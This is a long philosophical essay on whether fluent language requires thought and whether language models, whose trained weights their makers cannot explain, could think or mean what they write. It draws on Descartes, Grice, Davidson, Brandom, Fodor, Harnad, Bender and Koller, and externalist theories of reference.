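# Language without thought, and thought in machines their builders cannot explain

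## The two questions and what they ask

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes claimed that no machine could ever hold a conversation. He allowed that an engineer might build one that uttered words in response to touch, asking what you want when touched in one place and crying out that you are hurting it when touched in another. But he thought it inconceivable that a machine could rearrange its words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest human being can. He argued that each action of a machine needs its own arrangement of parts, and that nobody could fit enough arrangements into one machine to cover every turn that life, or a conversation, might take. He called human reason, by contrast, a universal instrument, good for all occasions. He therefore treated sensible conversation as a test that only a being with reason could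 pass.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting it piece by piece, and they now do much of what Descartes ruled out for machines. Millière and Buckner (2026) open their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, with his claim and observe that these systems converse fluently on virtually any topic. A model uses the same set of numbers to produce every remark, rather than a separate arrangement of parts for each, so Descartes's argument from counting arrangements does not apply to it. Either the apt answers of language models are a sign of thought, as his test implies, or the test is a bad one and a system can answer aptly without thinking.

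Language models also differ from the automata of his day in how they are made. A clockmaker shaped and placed each part of an automaton and could say what it was for. The companies that build language models don't set the numbers inside them by hand and can't say what each one is for. So there are two questions, which people often treat as one: whether something can master a language without thinking, and whether thought can arise in a system whose makers can't say how it works.

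### Why one answer does not settle the other

If fluent talk needs no thought, a machine's conversation is poor evidence that the machine thinks, though it may still think, and there may be other evidence that it does. If nothing can use language without thinking, then any chatbot that really uses language thinks. That leaves open whether chatbots really use language, and philosophers who accept the link between language and thought have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

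Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, start from the observation that people say a model answered their question and mean it literally. Answering is an act that makes no sense without beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that the model answered has reason to credit it with both. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason in the other direction. They argue that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if they were produced with certain intentions, and that the model cannot plausibly have such intentions, so its outputs are meaningless.

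People who think that talk can come without thought also disagree about language models. Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think* that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT, if it thought at all, would not be responding correctly to its evidence, so it does not think. On the natural reading, that makes it a fluent talker with no thoughts. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, grant that a machine with no intelligence could in principle talk like an adult by looking up stored replies, but they argue that language models do more than this. In their later survey, they find suggestive evidence that such networks can, at least in principle, reason in an undemanding sense.

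| Does fluent language need thought? | Can a machine think if its makers cannot explain it? | Who holds this, or leans towards it |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Millière and Buckner, with reservations about present models |
| No | No | Stoljar and Zhang, speaking of ChatGPT |
| Yes | Yes | Cappelen and Dever |
| Yes | No | Descartes, speaking of all machines; Hattiangadi and Schoubye, speaking of language models and the intentions they lack |

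None of the denials in the middle column depends on the makers' ignorance of how their machines work. Descartes denied reason to all machines. Stoljar and Zhang object to how ChatGPT responds to evidence, and their objection would stand even if its makers understood it perfectly.

### Thought, and the understanding of words

A good part of the disagreement comes from the word "thinking". In the most minimal sense, to think is to judge that something is so and to move from one such judgement to another, as in "it rained last night, so the ground is wet". *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which thoughts include judgements, standing beliefs and desires, thinking involves moving between them, and all of this may be nonconscious.

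A creature without words can think in this sense. Gottlieb and colleagues retell Buckner's example of lions, which do not usually hunt giraffes because a giraffe's kick is dangerous. One population has learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed cannot kick. A lioness who sees a giraffe there and treats it as prey has assessed the situation and drawn a practical conclusion.

Many philosophers require more. Paul Boghossian holds that a person who infers must *take* the premises to support the conclusion, and not merely have one belief cause another. This fits the way people hold one another responsible for reasoning badly. It is doubtful that the lioness reasons by that standard, and a language model would need beliefs before it could take one to support another. Some people use the word "thought" only for what is conscious. Others tie belief to action. In their view, believing that the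 ice is thin is partly being ready to keep off it, and a system that only produces text has few ways of being ready to act.

Reasoning can also be defined in a less demanding way, by how one step leads to the next. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" is association, in which one particular content calls up another, whereas concluding *q* from *p* and *if p then q* is a procedure that works the same way whatever *p* and *q* are about. Millière and Buckner think researchers can look inside a network for procedures that work regardless of content, without first settling whether the network has beliefs in any full sense.

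The thin sense of thought, the ability to judge and move between judgements, is the sensible place to begin because the richer senses add conditions to it. A system without this ability therefore can't think in any of the richer senses either, though having it may not be enough for any of them.

Understanding a language means grasping what its words are about well enough to draw the right conclusions in new cases. People can produce language without understanding it, as when a singer learns an aria by ear in a language she does not know and pronounces it perfectly. In their 2024 introduction, Millière and Buckner imagine a student who copies the answers to a test from a key found on the internet. The answers are correct, but the examiner learns nothing about the student from them, and the student would not know what to write if the questions changed.

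Language models sometimes fail when a question is changed. The 2026 survey mentions models that solve advanced mathematical problems but can fail on variations of an old trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Such failures are evidence against understanding, though not proof, because something unrelated to the ability being tested may have caused them. Success is also inconclusive, since the model may have seen the same question and its answer in training.

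By these definitions, anything that understands a language thinks, at least in a thin sense, because understanding involves drawing consequences, and drawing consequences means moving between judgements. If "mastering" a language included understanding it, then by definition nothing could master a language without thinking. The question about language is therefore worth investigating only if "mastering" means producing grammatical and relevant language on any subject that comes up, as judged by a listener.

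### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation loosely inspired by the brain. Numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome on. The network's output for a given input depends on how the units are connected and on the values of the weights.

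Before the network processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. OpenAI's GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". The cuts need not follow any sensible boundary. For the earlier GPT-3, the number 940 is one token, while 941 is two, "9" and "41". According to Millière and Buckner, this largely explains why such models can struggle with arithmetic on long numbers. Such failures are therefore little evidence about whether a model understands.

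From a sequence of tokens the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, written

P(tᵢ | t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the token in place *i* given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model should give "be" a high value. To write a whole reply, the software picks a likely token, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text.

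Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers, so the first predictions are worthless. The developers feed in text whose continuation they already have and calculate a loss for each prediction, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. An algorithm then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. The predictions become good over an enormous number of these steps.

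Most current models share a design, the transformer, whose central device is attention. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers that is at first the same wherever the token occurs. Attention makes the list depend on context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the word "it" refers to the class, and a network that is to continue the sentence sensibly must carry information from one word to the other. It does so in three steps:

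1. For each token the network computes three further lists, which engineers call a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the query of the current token with the key of every token so far, by multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products. This gives each of those tokens a score.
3. It converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the tokens' values in those proportions.

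The network repeats this across its layers, making several such comparisons in parallel in each one. Engineers designed the procedure, but training sets the weights that turn a token's list of numbers into its query, key and value, and so determines which words draw information from which others.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in text and computer code, often trillions of words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or keep up a conversation. To correct this, developers train it further on examples of requests with good replies, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may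 depend on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer.

Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered directly said "sugar cube". One that first wrote out and compared several candidates arrived at "coffee bean".

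Whether a network reasons depends on what goes on inside it, and the training goal alone does not reveal that. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else and so cannot reason. Anyone who argues this way overlooks the later training, which has other aims, and mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Rebutting this argument does not show that language models think.

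### The program and the weights

People sometimes say that nobody understands the code of a language model. This is true of only one of the two very different things they could mean by "code".

People write the programs that train and run language models, and these programs can be short. *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2* (Carlini, 2023) presents a program that runs GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and fits on roughly one printed page. The transformer takes up about 600 of its 3,000 bytes; the rest loads files, cuts text into tokens and multiplies tables of numbers. By Carlini's account, almost nothing essential is missing "except for the actual model weights". His program only runs a finished model, but a program that trains one can also be short. *microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) presents 200 lines of Python code that both train and run a small model of the same family, and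 comments, "Everything else is just efficiency." That comment is about the algorithm; nobody could train a leading model with those 200 lines in any reasonable time. The engineering that makes such training possible is a large body of work, but engineers wrote that too and can explain it.

Willison noted in November 2023, on his blog page *13 items tagged “andrejkarpathy”*, that the file for Llama 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 gigabytes, because each weight is a number two bytes long. That many bytes of text, printed at 3,000 characters a page, would fill more than 46 million pages. No programmer typed these numbers. People influenced them indirectly, by choosing the texts, the network's design, the example replies and the rewards, but nobody chose the value of any given weight, and nobody could explain the reason for it as a programmer can for a line of code.

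The question of whether thought can arise in a machine its makers cannot explain is about the machine's weights, not secrecy. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights whose developers released the weights, training code, training settings and data mixture. An engineer with all of this can follow every multiplication between a question and the model's answer and still not know what any particular weight contributes to that answer.

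## Arguments that speaking a language requires thinking

Descartes took sensible conversation for a sign of reason because he thought no machine could have enough parts to manage it. In the twentieth century several philosophers linked talk to thought in a way that does not depend on how the talker is built. They argued from what it is to say something, and their argument comes down to three premises:

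1. To speak is to mean something by one's words.
2. To mean something by one's words is to have certain intentions, or to take on certain commitments.
3. Having such intentions, or taking on such commitments, requires thought.

If all three premises are true, nothing can speak without thinking. The philosophers who defend them disagree about what it is to mean something and about whether thought could exist without speech.

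### Grice on what a speaker means

In *Meaning* (1957), the British philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two uses of the word "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. But three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left. Words have the second kind of meaning, which Grice called non-natural, and he wanted to know what it consists in.

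Paul Grice argued that habit does not explain what a speaker means. People tend to put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, so anyone who sees them do it will conclude that they are going to one, but nobody says anything by putting on a tail coat. Intending someone to believe something is not enough either. A man who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to suspect its owner, but he has not told the detective anything. Even making the intention obvious is not enough. When Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognize that he wants this, but the head would convince her whatever he intended.

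Grice compares a photograph with a drawing to show what it takes for a speaker to mean something. If someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mrs X being too familiar with another man, Mr X will suspect his wife, just as he would if he had found the photograph by accident. A drawing of the same scene will make him suspicious only if he thinks the person who drew it was trying to inform him of something and not just doodling. On Grice's account, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to produce some effect in an audience *by means of* the audience's recognising that intention. Recognising the intention must also give the audience a reason for the response, and not merely cause it. For example, a grunt intended to make a man blush would not mean anything if he were built to blush automatically whenever he recognised that intention.

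Asking for the salt does not seem to take much mental work, and Grice denied that his account filled conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Few speakers plan their words consciously. We assume that a speaker intends what people normally convey by the words, and if that leaves doubt, we look at the circumstances. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. These criteria help us tell *which* intention a person has, once we assume that the person has some. We cannot use them to decide whether to make that assumption about a chatbot, even though its replies usually fit both normal usage and the circumstances.

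Grice's account requires a speaker to have a thought about what the hearer will think about the speaker's own intention. Bar-On (2019), in *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*, objects to what this implies about how language began. Grice imagined a creature that yelps on purpose to make another believe it is in pain, and that gradually comes to use signs with no natural link to its state. The creature and its audience must be able to form and detect intentions about intentions before they have a language. Bar-On thinks this makes the origin of thought as puzzling as the origin of language was. Her objection counts against the claim that such complex thoughts came before language, but not against the claim that people who speak now have them. One may still wonder whether a two-year-old who says "juice" has such complex thoughts.

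### Davidson on speaking and believing

In *Thought and talk* (1975), the American philosopher Donald Davidson calls it evident that speaking depends on thinking, "for to speak is to express thoughts." For example, someone who tells us in English that the candle is out must want her words to be true in exactly one case, when a particular candle is not burning as she speaks, and she must believe that the sounds she is making have that meaning. A fluent speaker pays no attention to these thoughts, but someone who lacked them would not be speaking English, and someone who lacked any thoughts of this kind would not be speaking at all. Because the intention concerns when the words are true, a person talking to herself could have it, whereas Grice's intention requires a real or imagined audience.

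Davidson supported the link between speaking and thinking by asking how anyone could learn a stranger's language from scratch. Couto (2022) gives the standard illustration, in which a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai" and points to a rabbit in the grass. An interpreter who takes the word to mean "rabbit" also assumes that the speaker believes there is a rabbit there. If the speaker took the animal for a small dog, the same word and gesture would support a different translation. The interpreter therefore has to work out meanings and beliefs together.

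People's sincere words usually match their beliefs, but *Expression, Thought and Language* suggests that this may be a fact about how people behave rather than part of what it is to speak. The match may hold because we generally know what we are thinking and what our words mean. If so, fluent speech would be good evidence of thought but not proof of it. However, this explanation assumes that the speaker thinks and knows things, so it doesn't tell us much about a speaker that might not think.

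Davidson is better known for the converse claim, that thought requires language. He held that a creature cannot have a thought unless it interprets someone else's speech, so thought and language each require the other. Couto illustrates two of his reasons with a dog, Fido, who wags his tail when his owner comes home. We say Fido believes that his owner is home, but if the owner is the President of the United States, we cannot tell from Fido's behaviour whether he also believes that the President is home. The second reason is that to have a belief about owners, Fido would need many other beliefs about what owners are. Bar-On sets out a further reason, that a believer must know that a belief can be false, and can learn this only by comparing their own view of a thing with what another speaker says about it.

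Some of Davidson's readers dispute these arguments. Couto thinks they show only that we could never confirm that a wordless animal thinks, not that it has no thoughts. *Language and Thought* (2013), a chapter in a companion to Davidson's work, argues against his view that thought and talk emerge together, saying that we interpret non-linguistic utterances before linguistic ones. For instance, we may learn from a groan what someone wants before we know a word of their language.

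The argument that speech requires thought does not depend on any of this. A person can accept it and still believe that the lioness by the riverbed makes a judgement about the giraffe. Grice and Davidson both accepted it, though Grice took thought to be more basic than language and Davidson took neither to be more basic.

### Sellars and Brandom on the parrot

Someone trains a parrot to say "That's red" whenever a red thing is in front of it. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the American philosopher Robert Brandom asks what distinguishes the parrot from a person who looks at the same thing and reports that it is red. Both respond reliably to red things, as a thermostat does to cold. Iron also sorts its surroundings into two kinds, by rusting in some and not in others. Brandom considers it uninformative to say that the person is aware of the colour and the parrot is not,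 until someone explains what that awareness amounts to.

He takes his explanation from Wilfrid Sellars, who held that a response is a report only if it is a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. The person knows, in practice, that a scarlet thing is red, that a red thing is coloured, and that a thing that is red all over is not green. The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as following from anything or ruling anything out. It follows that nobody can have just one concept, because grasping a concept means knowing how it bears on others. It also follows that no language could consist only of reports like the parrot's.

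These inferences need not be formal logic. For Sellars, part of knowing what "west" and "east" mean is accepting that if Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton, then Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh. He rejected the view that such steps are only associations that "mimic inference, concealing their intellectual nudity with stolen 'therefores'." He was defending ordinary human reasoning, but the phrase fits what sceptics suspect of language models.

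Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, adds that people who make a claim commit themselves to it and become responsible for what they have said. Anyone who says that the candle is out may have to give a reason, and cannot go on to say that it is burning without taking something back. On this version of the argument, a speaker must be someone who can be obliged to give reasons, but doesn't need Grice's intentions about the hearer's state of mind. Speaking still requires thought, because knowing what follows from a claim, and what counts against it, is already the ability to move between judgements.

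Gauker (2026) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what the moves in this game are or how to evaluate them. Sellars modelled thought on speech to oneself and so, in Gauker's view, neglected the simplest exchanges between two people. Gauker proposes that these exchanges rest on thinking in images, and that people talk about meaning in order to regulate conversation. If he is right, the premise that meaning consists in intentions or commitments is false for the most basic kind of talk. His account still doesn't support the idea of speech without a mind, because it bases speech on a kind of cognition.

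### Fodor and the priority of thought

For Sellars and Brandom, a thought gets its content from the part it could play in giving reasons, which people learn to do by talking. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor instead proposed that we do much of our thinking in a "language of thought", an inner system of symbols that combine as words do, and that public languages express thoughts we already have in it. He meant this hypothesis to explain, among other things, why anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. On his account, the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.

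Bar-On places Fodor among the philosophers who adopted Grice's explanation of meaning by states of mind and hoped to explain those states, in turn, without mentioning minds. Grice himself did not want to take that second step. The step matters for machines because it removes one reason for thinking that they could never meet the third premise. If having a thought consists of having the right inner symbols and the right processes working on them, a device could have thoughts too. Fodor therefore supports the claim that speech requires thought while leaving open that something other than an animal might both speak and think. Millière and Buckner report that researchers still dispute whether the workings of transformers amount to anything like a language of thought.

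### A parrot, a sleeper, an ant and a promise

All of these philosophers would deny that the trained parrot says anything. A person in the next room who knows about the training could still learn from the squawk that something red has come in, but only in the way a doctor learns from spots that a child has measles. In Grice's terms, the squawk has natural meaning, but the parrot means nothing by it.

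Sleep talking is a harder case. Suppose a woman says clearly in her sleep, "The candle is out." The sentence is good English, and her husband knows when it would be true. If he wakes and finds the candle burning, he cannot fairly say that she lied or even that she was mistaken. By Davidson's standard she was not speaking, though her words were English. She may have been dreaming of a candle, in which case there was some thought behind the words. If there was none, she could produce the sentence only because she had learned English while awake. So a person can produce a meaningful sentence without meaning anything by it at the time, but it does not follow that something that has never meant anything could produce one.

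In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that crawls over a patch of sand and by chance leaves a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not intend to draw him, so Putnam concluded that it has not depicted him. The same would seem to be true if the line had happened to spell Churchill's name. A mark is not about something merely because it looks like a picture or a word.

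A language model's sentences resemble English because people's writing shaped its weights. Hilary Putnam's ant, to which people sometimes compare models, draws a line in the sand that looks like Churchill by luck. If a chatbot prints Churchill's name in a reply about the Second World War, it does so because people wrote about Churchill. Putnam's example shows that a line or a word needs intention or some other connection to refer to Churchill, but not which connections would be enough.

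Suppose that a shop's chatbot tells a customer, "I promise to cancel your order today." If the customer asks whether the parcel will still come, the chatbot will probably say no. If the customer then says that the parcel has already left the warehouse, it may take the promise back. Outwardly, at least, the chatbot handles much of what follows from its words, which the parrot cannot do. The responsibility that Brandom requires is much harder to find. If the parcel arrives anyway and the card is charged, the customer has a complaint against the shop. The shop can owe a refund, but it is unclear what the chatbot could owe, or how anyone would hold it to account.

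On one sensible description, the shop made the promise and the chatbot was its means of doing so, like a printed notice in the window. The people who answer for the promise have thoughts, but the chatbot that composed the sentence need not. On another description, the chatbot itself promised, and anyone who accepts that must, by the three premises, credit it with thought. We can't use the premises to decide which description is correct, because to apply them we must first know whether the chatbot made a promise or only produced the words of one.

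### Text without a speaker

Even if all three premises are true, they may not show that language requires thought. They concern what philosophers call speech acts, the things people do with words, such as telling, asking and promising. Grammatical, meaningful text might still be possible without a speaker.

Grice himself discussed a similar case. When a traffic light turns red, the change means that the traffic is to stop, but it would be unnatural to say that anybody, even the authority that runs the lights, meant this by that particular change. He thought that somebody's intentions must nevertheless be involved. The light has no intentions, so they are presumably those of the people who set up the system and the drivers who go along with it.

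Like the red light, an English sentence has a standing meaning, which Grice tentatively traced to what people in general intend when they use it. So the sleeper's sentence can be about a candle even though she wasn't telling anyone anything. Millière and Buckner describe several philosophers who think a language model's text can likewise inherit meaning from the human writing the model was trained on.

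If Grice was right that standing meanings depend on what people mean on particular occasions, the argument still shows that a meaningful language needs thinkers somewhere in its history. If none of its users had ever had a thought, there would be no meanings for later users to inherit. But this is weaker than the intended conclusion that speaking a language requires thinking, because it allows that some of the things that now produce sentences in the language do not think.

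A defender of the argument might reply that text without a speaker is not a use of language, just as chessmen that fall into a checkmate position are not a game of chess. This is a fair point about what counts as playing or speaking, but it does not show that the position isn't checkmate.

### Two senses of "language"

Both sides can be right if "language" has a thin sense and a thick one. In the thin sense, a system has a language if it produces grammatical sentences that suit the conversation and that a reader can understand by their standing meanings. In the thick sense, it must also use those sentences to tell people what is so, ask them questions and make promises, and it must mean what it says. The three premises support the claim that language in the thick sense requires thought. They do not settle whether a system could have language in the thin sense, on any subject that came up,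 without thinking. That depends on what it takes to produce such text, which we cannot learn by analyzing the word "speak".

Language models have language in the thin sense, and the dispute is over whether they also have it in the thick sense. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) say that ChatGPT does, and argue that "ChatGPT understands questions" is not metaphor, loose talk or pretence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would grant ChatGPT language only in the thin sense. Fluency alone cannot settle the dispute, because the thin sense already includes it.

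## Whether words can have meaning when their producer does not think

Anyone who reads English can understand an English sentence from a language model, but the reader may be supplying the meaning, as people do when they see faces in clouds. Some researchers think a language model's words mean nothing in themselves, because the model learned them from text and has had no contact with the things the text describes. Others have proposed ways its words could have meaning, only some of which would require the model to think.

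### From symbol to symbol

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), imagined a person trying to learn Chinese with only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each unfamiliar word she looks up leads only to more unfamiliar characters, so she never learns what any of them means. Harnad thinks the task is impossible if Chinese is to be her first language. If she already speaks another language, it is very hard but perhaps not hopeless. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages with little more to go on, but they already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world.

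Harnad was arguing against the theory that the mind is a system of symbols and that thinking consists in manipulating them by rules that depend only on their shapes. We can interpret such symbols as being about horses, but we can do the same with the print in a book, which gets its meaning from people. Harnad wanted to know how symbols could have a meaning of their own. He proposed that some of them must be connected to the senses. A creature that sees horses can learn which features distinguish a horse from a donkey, and can attach a name to whatever has them. Once it has enough such names, it can learn others by definition. For example, if it can pick out horses and tell young animals from old ones, it can learn from a dictionary what a foal is.

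Language models are neural networks, which Harnad did not count as symbol systems. He even suggested that a network could learn the features that connect names to things. But a network that learns only from text seems to be in the same position as the woman with the dictionary, because it receives only strings of symbols.

### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding), turned this worry into an argument about language models. By *form* they mean whatever is observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define *meaning* as a relation

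M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things people intend to communicate, and M contains the pair (e, i) if people can use the expression e to get i across. To understand an utterance is to recover i from e. A listener does this with the help of the expression's standing meaning, which also connects it to something outside language. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. A system trained only to predict text receives nothing but form.
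2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information for a system to learn that relation.
4. Therefore, a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which Bender and Koller support with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. A may not notice as long as she only wants to chat about her day. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can write "Cool idea, great job!"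 because B used to answer similar messages that way. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from the couple of sticks she has grabbed, the octopus cannot help her.

When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give usable advice about bears, so the story is a poor guide to the limits of what a text-trained system can say. The octopus had overheard only two people's small talk, whereas developers train models on a vast amount of writing, much of it about animals, weapons and emergencies. Bender and Koller had considered this objection and thought the quantity of text irrelevant. They argued that people always have new things to say, so a system without meanings would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system that doesn't understand its replies need not have memorised them, and Millière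 and Buckner cite evidence that language models produce text that is absent from their training data. If good advice about bears requires a grasp of meaning, models have acquired some, which counts against the third premise. If it does not, a system that understood nothing could have given A a helpful reply, so her plea was the wrong test of understanding.

They also point out that children do not learn language from form alone. In the research they cite, Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. Infants learning English could pick up distinctions between Mandarin sounds from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television. These findings are good evidence about children but weaker evidence about what anything could learn from text, because a model is trained on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears.

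Bender and Koller's conclusion applies only to systems trained just to predict text. Developers train chatbots further, and Bender and Koller accept that other kinds of data could teach a system some meaning. Their conclusion also concerns what a system can *learn*, and a person can produce meaningful words without having learned what they mean. A painter who knows no Welsh, for example, can paint a Welsh road sign that drivers read as an instruction to slow down. Bender and Koller say that the octopus's messages make no sense in themselves and that A supplies the sense when she reads them. But the road sign suggests that words may have a meaning that neither their producer nor their reader gave them.

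### Borrowing reference from other speakers

The case that words can have meaning when their producer does not think begins with names. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts Putnam's example of the ant. In this version, ants leave tracks that happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." A logic student named Luke sends the same sentence as a text message. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it was false, because Kurt Gödel, not Peano, proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Although the ants have not said anything, Luke has said something false about Peano.

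Luke's beliefs do not explain why he is talking about Peano, since the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen, following Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke, hold that Luke refers to Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back, through a chain of other users, to Peano himself. Philosophers call this view *externalism*, because what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

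Putnam's best-known example is a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes like H₂O but has a different chemical makeup. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on both planets believe the same things about what they call "water". Even so, the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet, because that is the liquid each planet's people have been using it for. Speakers can also rely on experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

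If this is how reference works, the text in a model's training data is more than form, because its history connects it to Peano, water and beeches, whether or not the model has any access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, and that its ordinary-looking conversation is evidence that it does. They do not claim to have shown that models' words refer. Belonging may require drawing some of the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but they see no special difficulty in this because language models learn about connections between words.

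Intentions are a more serious obstacle. Suppose Luke likes the sound of "Peano" and gives the name to his dog. The name came to him through the same chain, but when he calls the dog he is not referring to the mathematician. Kripke therefore required a person who picks up a name to *intend* to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. Putnam had a similar condition for words like "water". Millière and Buckner cite Ostertag's objection that it is unclear whether a language model can form such an intention. If it cannot, and Kripke was right, its words have not inherited their reference.

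According to their survey, Koch answers that a model's design can replace the intention Kripke required. Kripke's aim was to guarantee that later uses of a name continue earlier ones, and developers build language models to reproduce the patterns of earlier use. Pepp would drop the requirement. She argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass a reference on, citing children's use of language and cases in which people refer to something involuntarily. Borg also thinks that a model's words get their standing meaning from the linguistic community, but she denies that the model has the kind of aboutness that would require agency or conscious understanding.

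Pepp's view implies that a tape recorder's words refer, which is not absurd. A recording of a lecture on Peano is about Peano, even if nobody would say the machine was telling us about him. The case of the dog doesn't threaten her view much either. Luke's new intention breaks the chain in that case, but it doesn't follow that an unbroken chain needs an intention to sustain it. However, the recorder repeats sentences that somebody once meant, whereas a language model composes new ones, and the history of each word may not be enough to give a new sentence a definite meaning.

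Hattiangadi and Schoubye press this point with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing she has seen the animal. It is in fact a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, and they take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determines what she said, even when another interpretation fits the situation better. They also give cases that don't depend on ambiguous words. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. We could ask a person who wrote this what she meant, but if a model wrote it without intending anything, there would be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses.

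They extend this to all language. Any string of letters could have meant something else, and its meaning depends on people's conventions. But a speaker's intentions are needed to determine which conventions apply, as when "boot" means part of a car in Britain and footwear in Canada. They therefore call all of a model's outputs meaningless, although they accept that readers can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them.

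The cases about Sita show that a speaker's intention, when there is one, prevails over the context. They leave open whether context can settle the meaning when there is no intention. If a model writes a report of a cricket match and mentions that the captain broke his bat, it is natural to say that the sentence is about a cricket bat, and not merely that readers will take it that way. In the case of the red glasses, the words may have no definite meaning. So a model's text is sometimes indeterminate where a person's would not be, but this does not make all of it meaningless.

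The word "I" is a harder case. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs asked GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, which was whether it had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3 gave a believable first-person answer about feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. The words "anxious" and "virus" can inherit their meaning from earlier users. But "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so earlier users cannot supply its reference, and if GPT-3 is not a speaker, "I" refers to nobody. Durt and colleagues explain the answer without attributing understanding to the model. They argue that people's use of language follows patterns to a surprising extent, that a model can rearrange those patterns into text that makes sense to people, and that readers fill in the missing context.

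### Libraries and new names

Lederman and Mahowald, as Millière and Buckner report, explain the idea of inheritance by comparing language models to libraries. On the view they call *bibliotechnism*, a language model is a cultural technology whose output has meaning because it derives from what people wrote. A library can hold a great deal of information about bears without thinking about them. On this view, a model can likewise transmit meaning without thinking, even though, unlike a library, it rearranges what it holds.

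Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise the difficulty that models seem able to coin names. Suppose a user asks a model to draw a castle out of typed characters. The model labels one of the towers "Oswin's Keep" and then writes that Oswin's Keep has three windows. The tower did not exist until the model drew it, so there is no earlier reference for the model to pass on, and giving something a new name seems to require an intention to name it.

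Lederman and Mahowald respond by adding a version of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if ascribing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. On this view, the model intends to refer to the tower if that intention best explains how it uses "Oswin's Keep". Pepp suggests something less demanding. She thinks a creature can have a particular object in mind without language or full-blown intentions, and that a model might do this by processing its input and its own text. Both answers attribute some kind of mental state to the model, so using either to explain the new names makes the library view less independent of thought.

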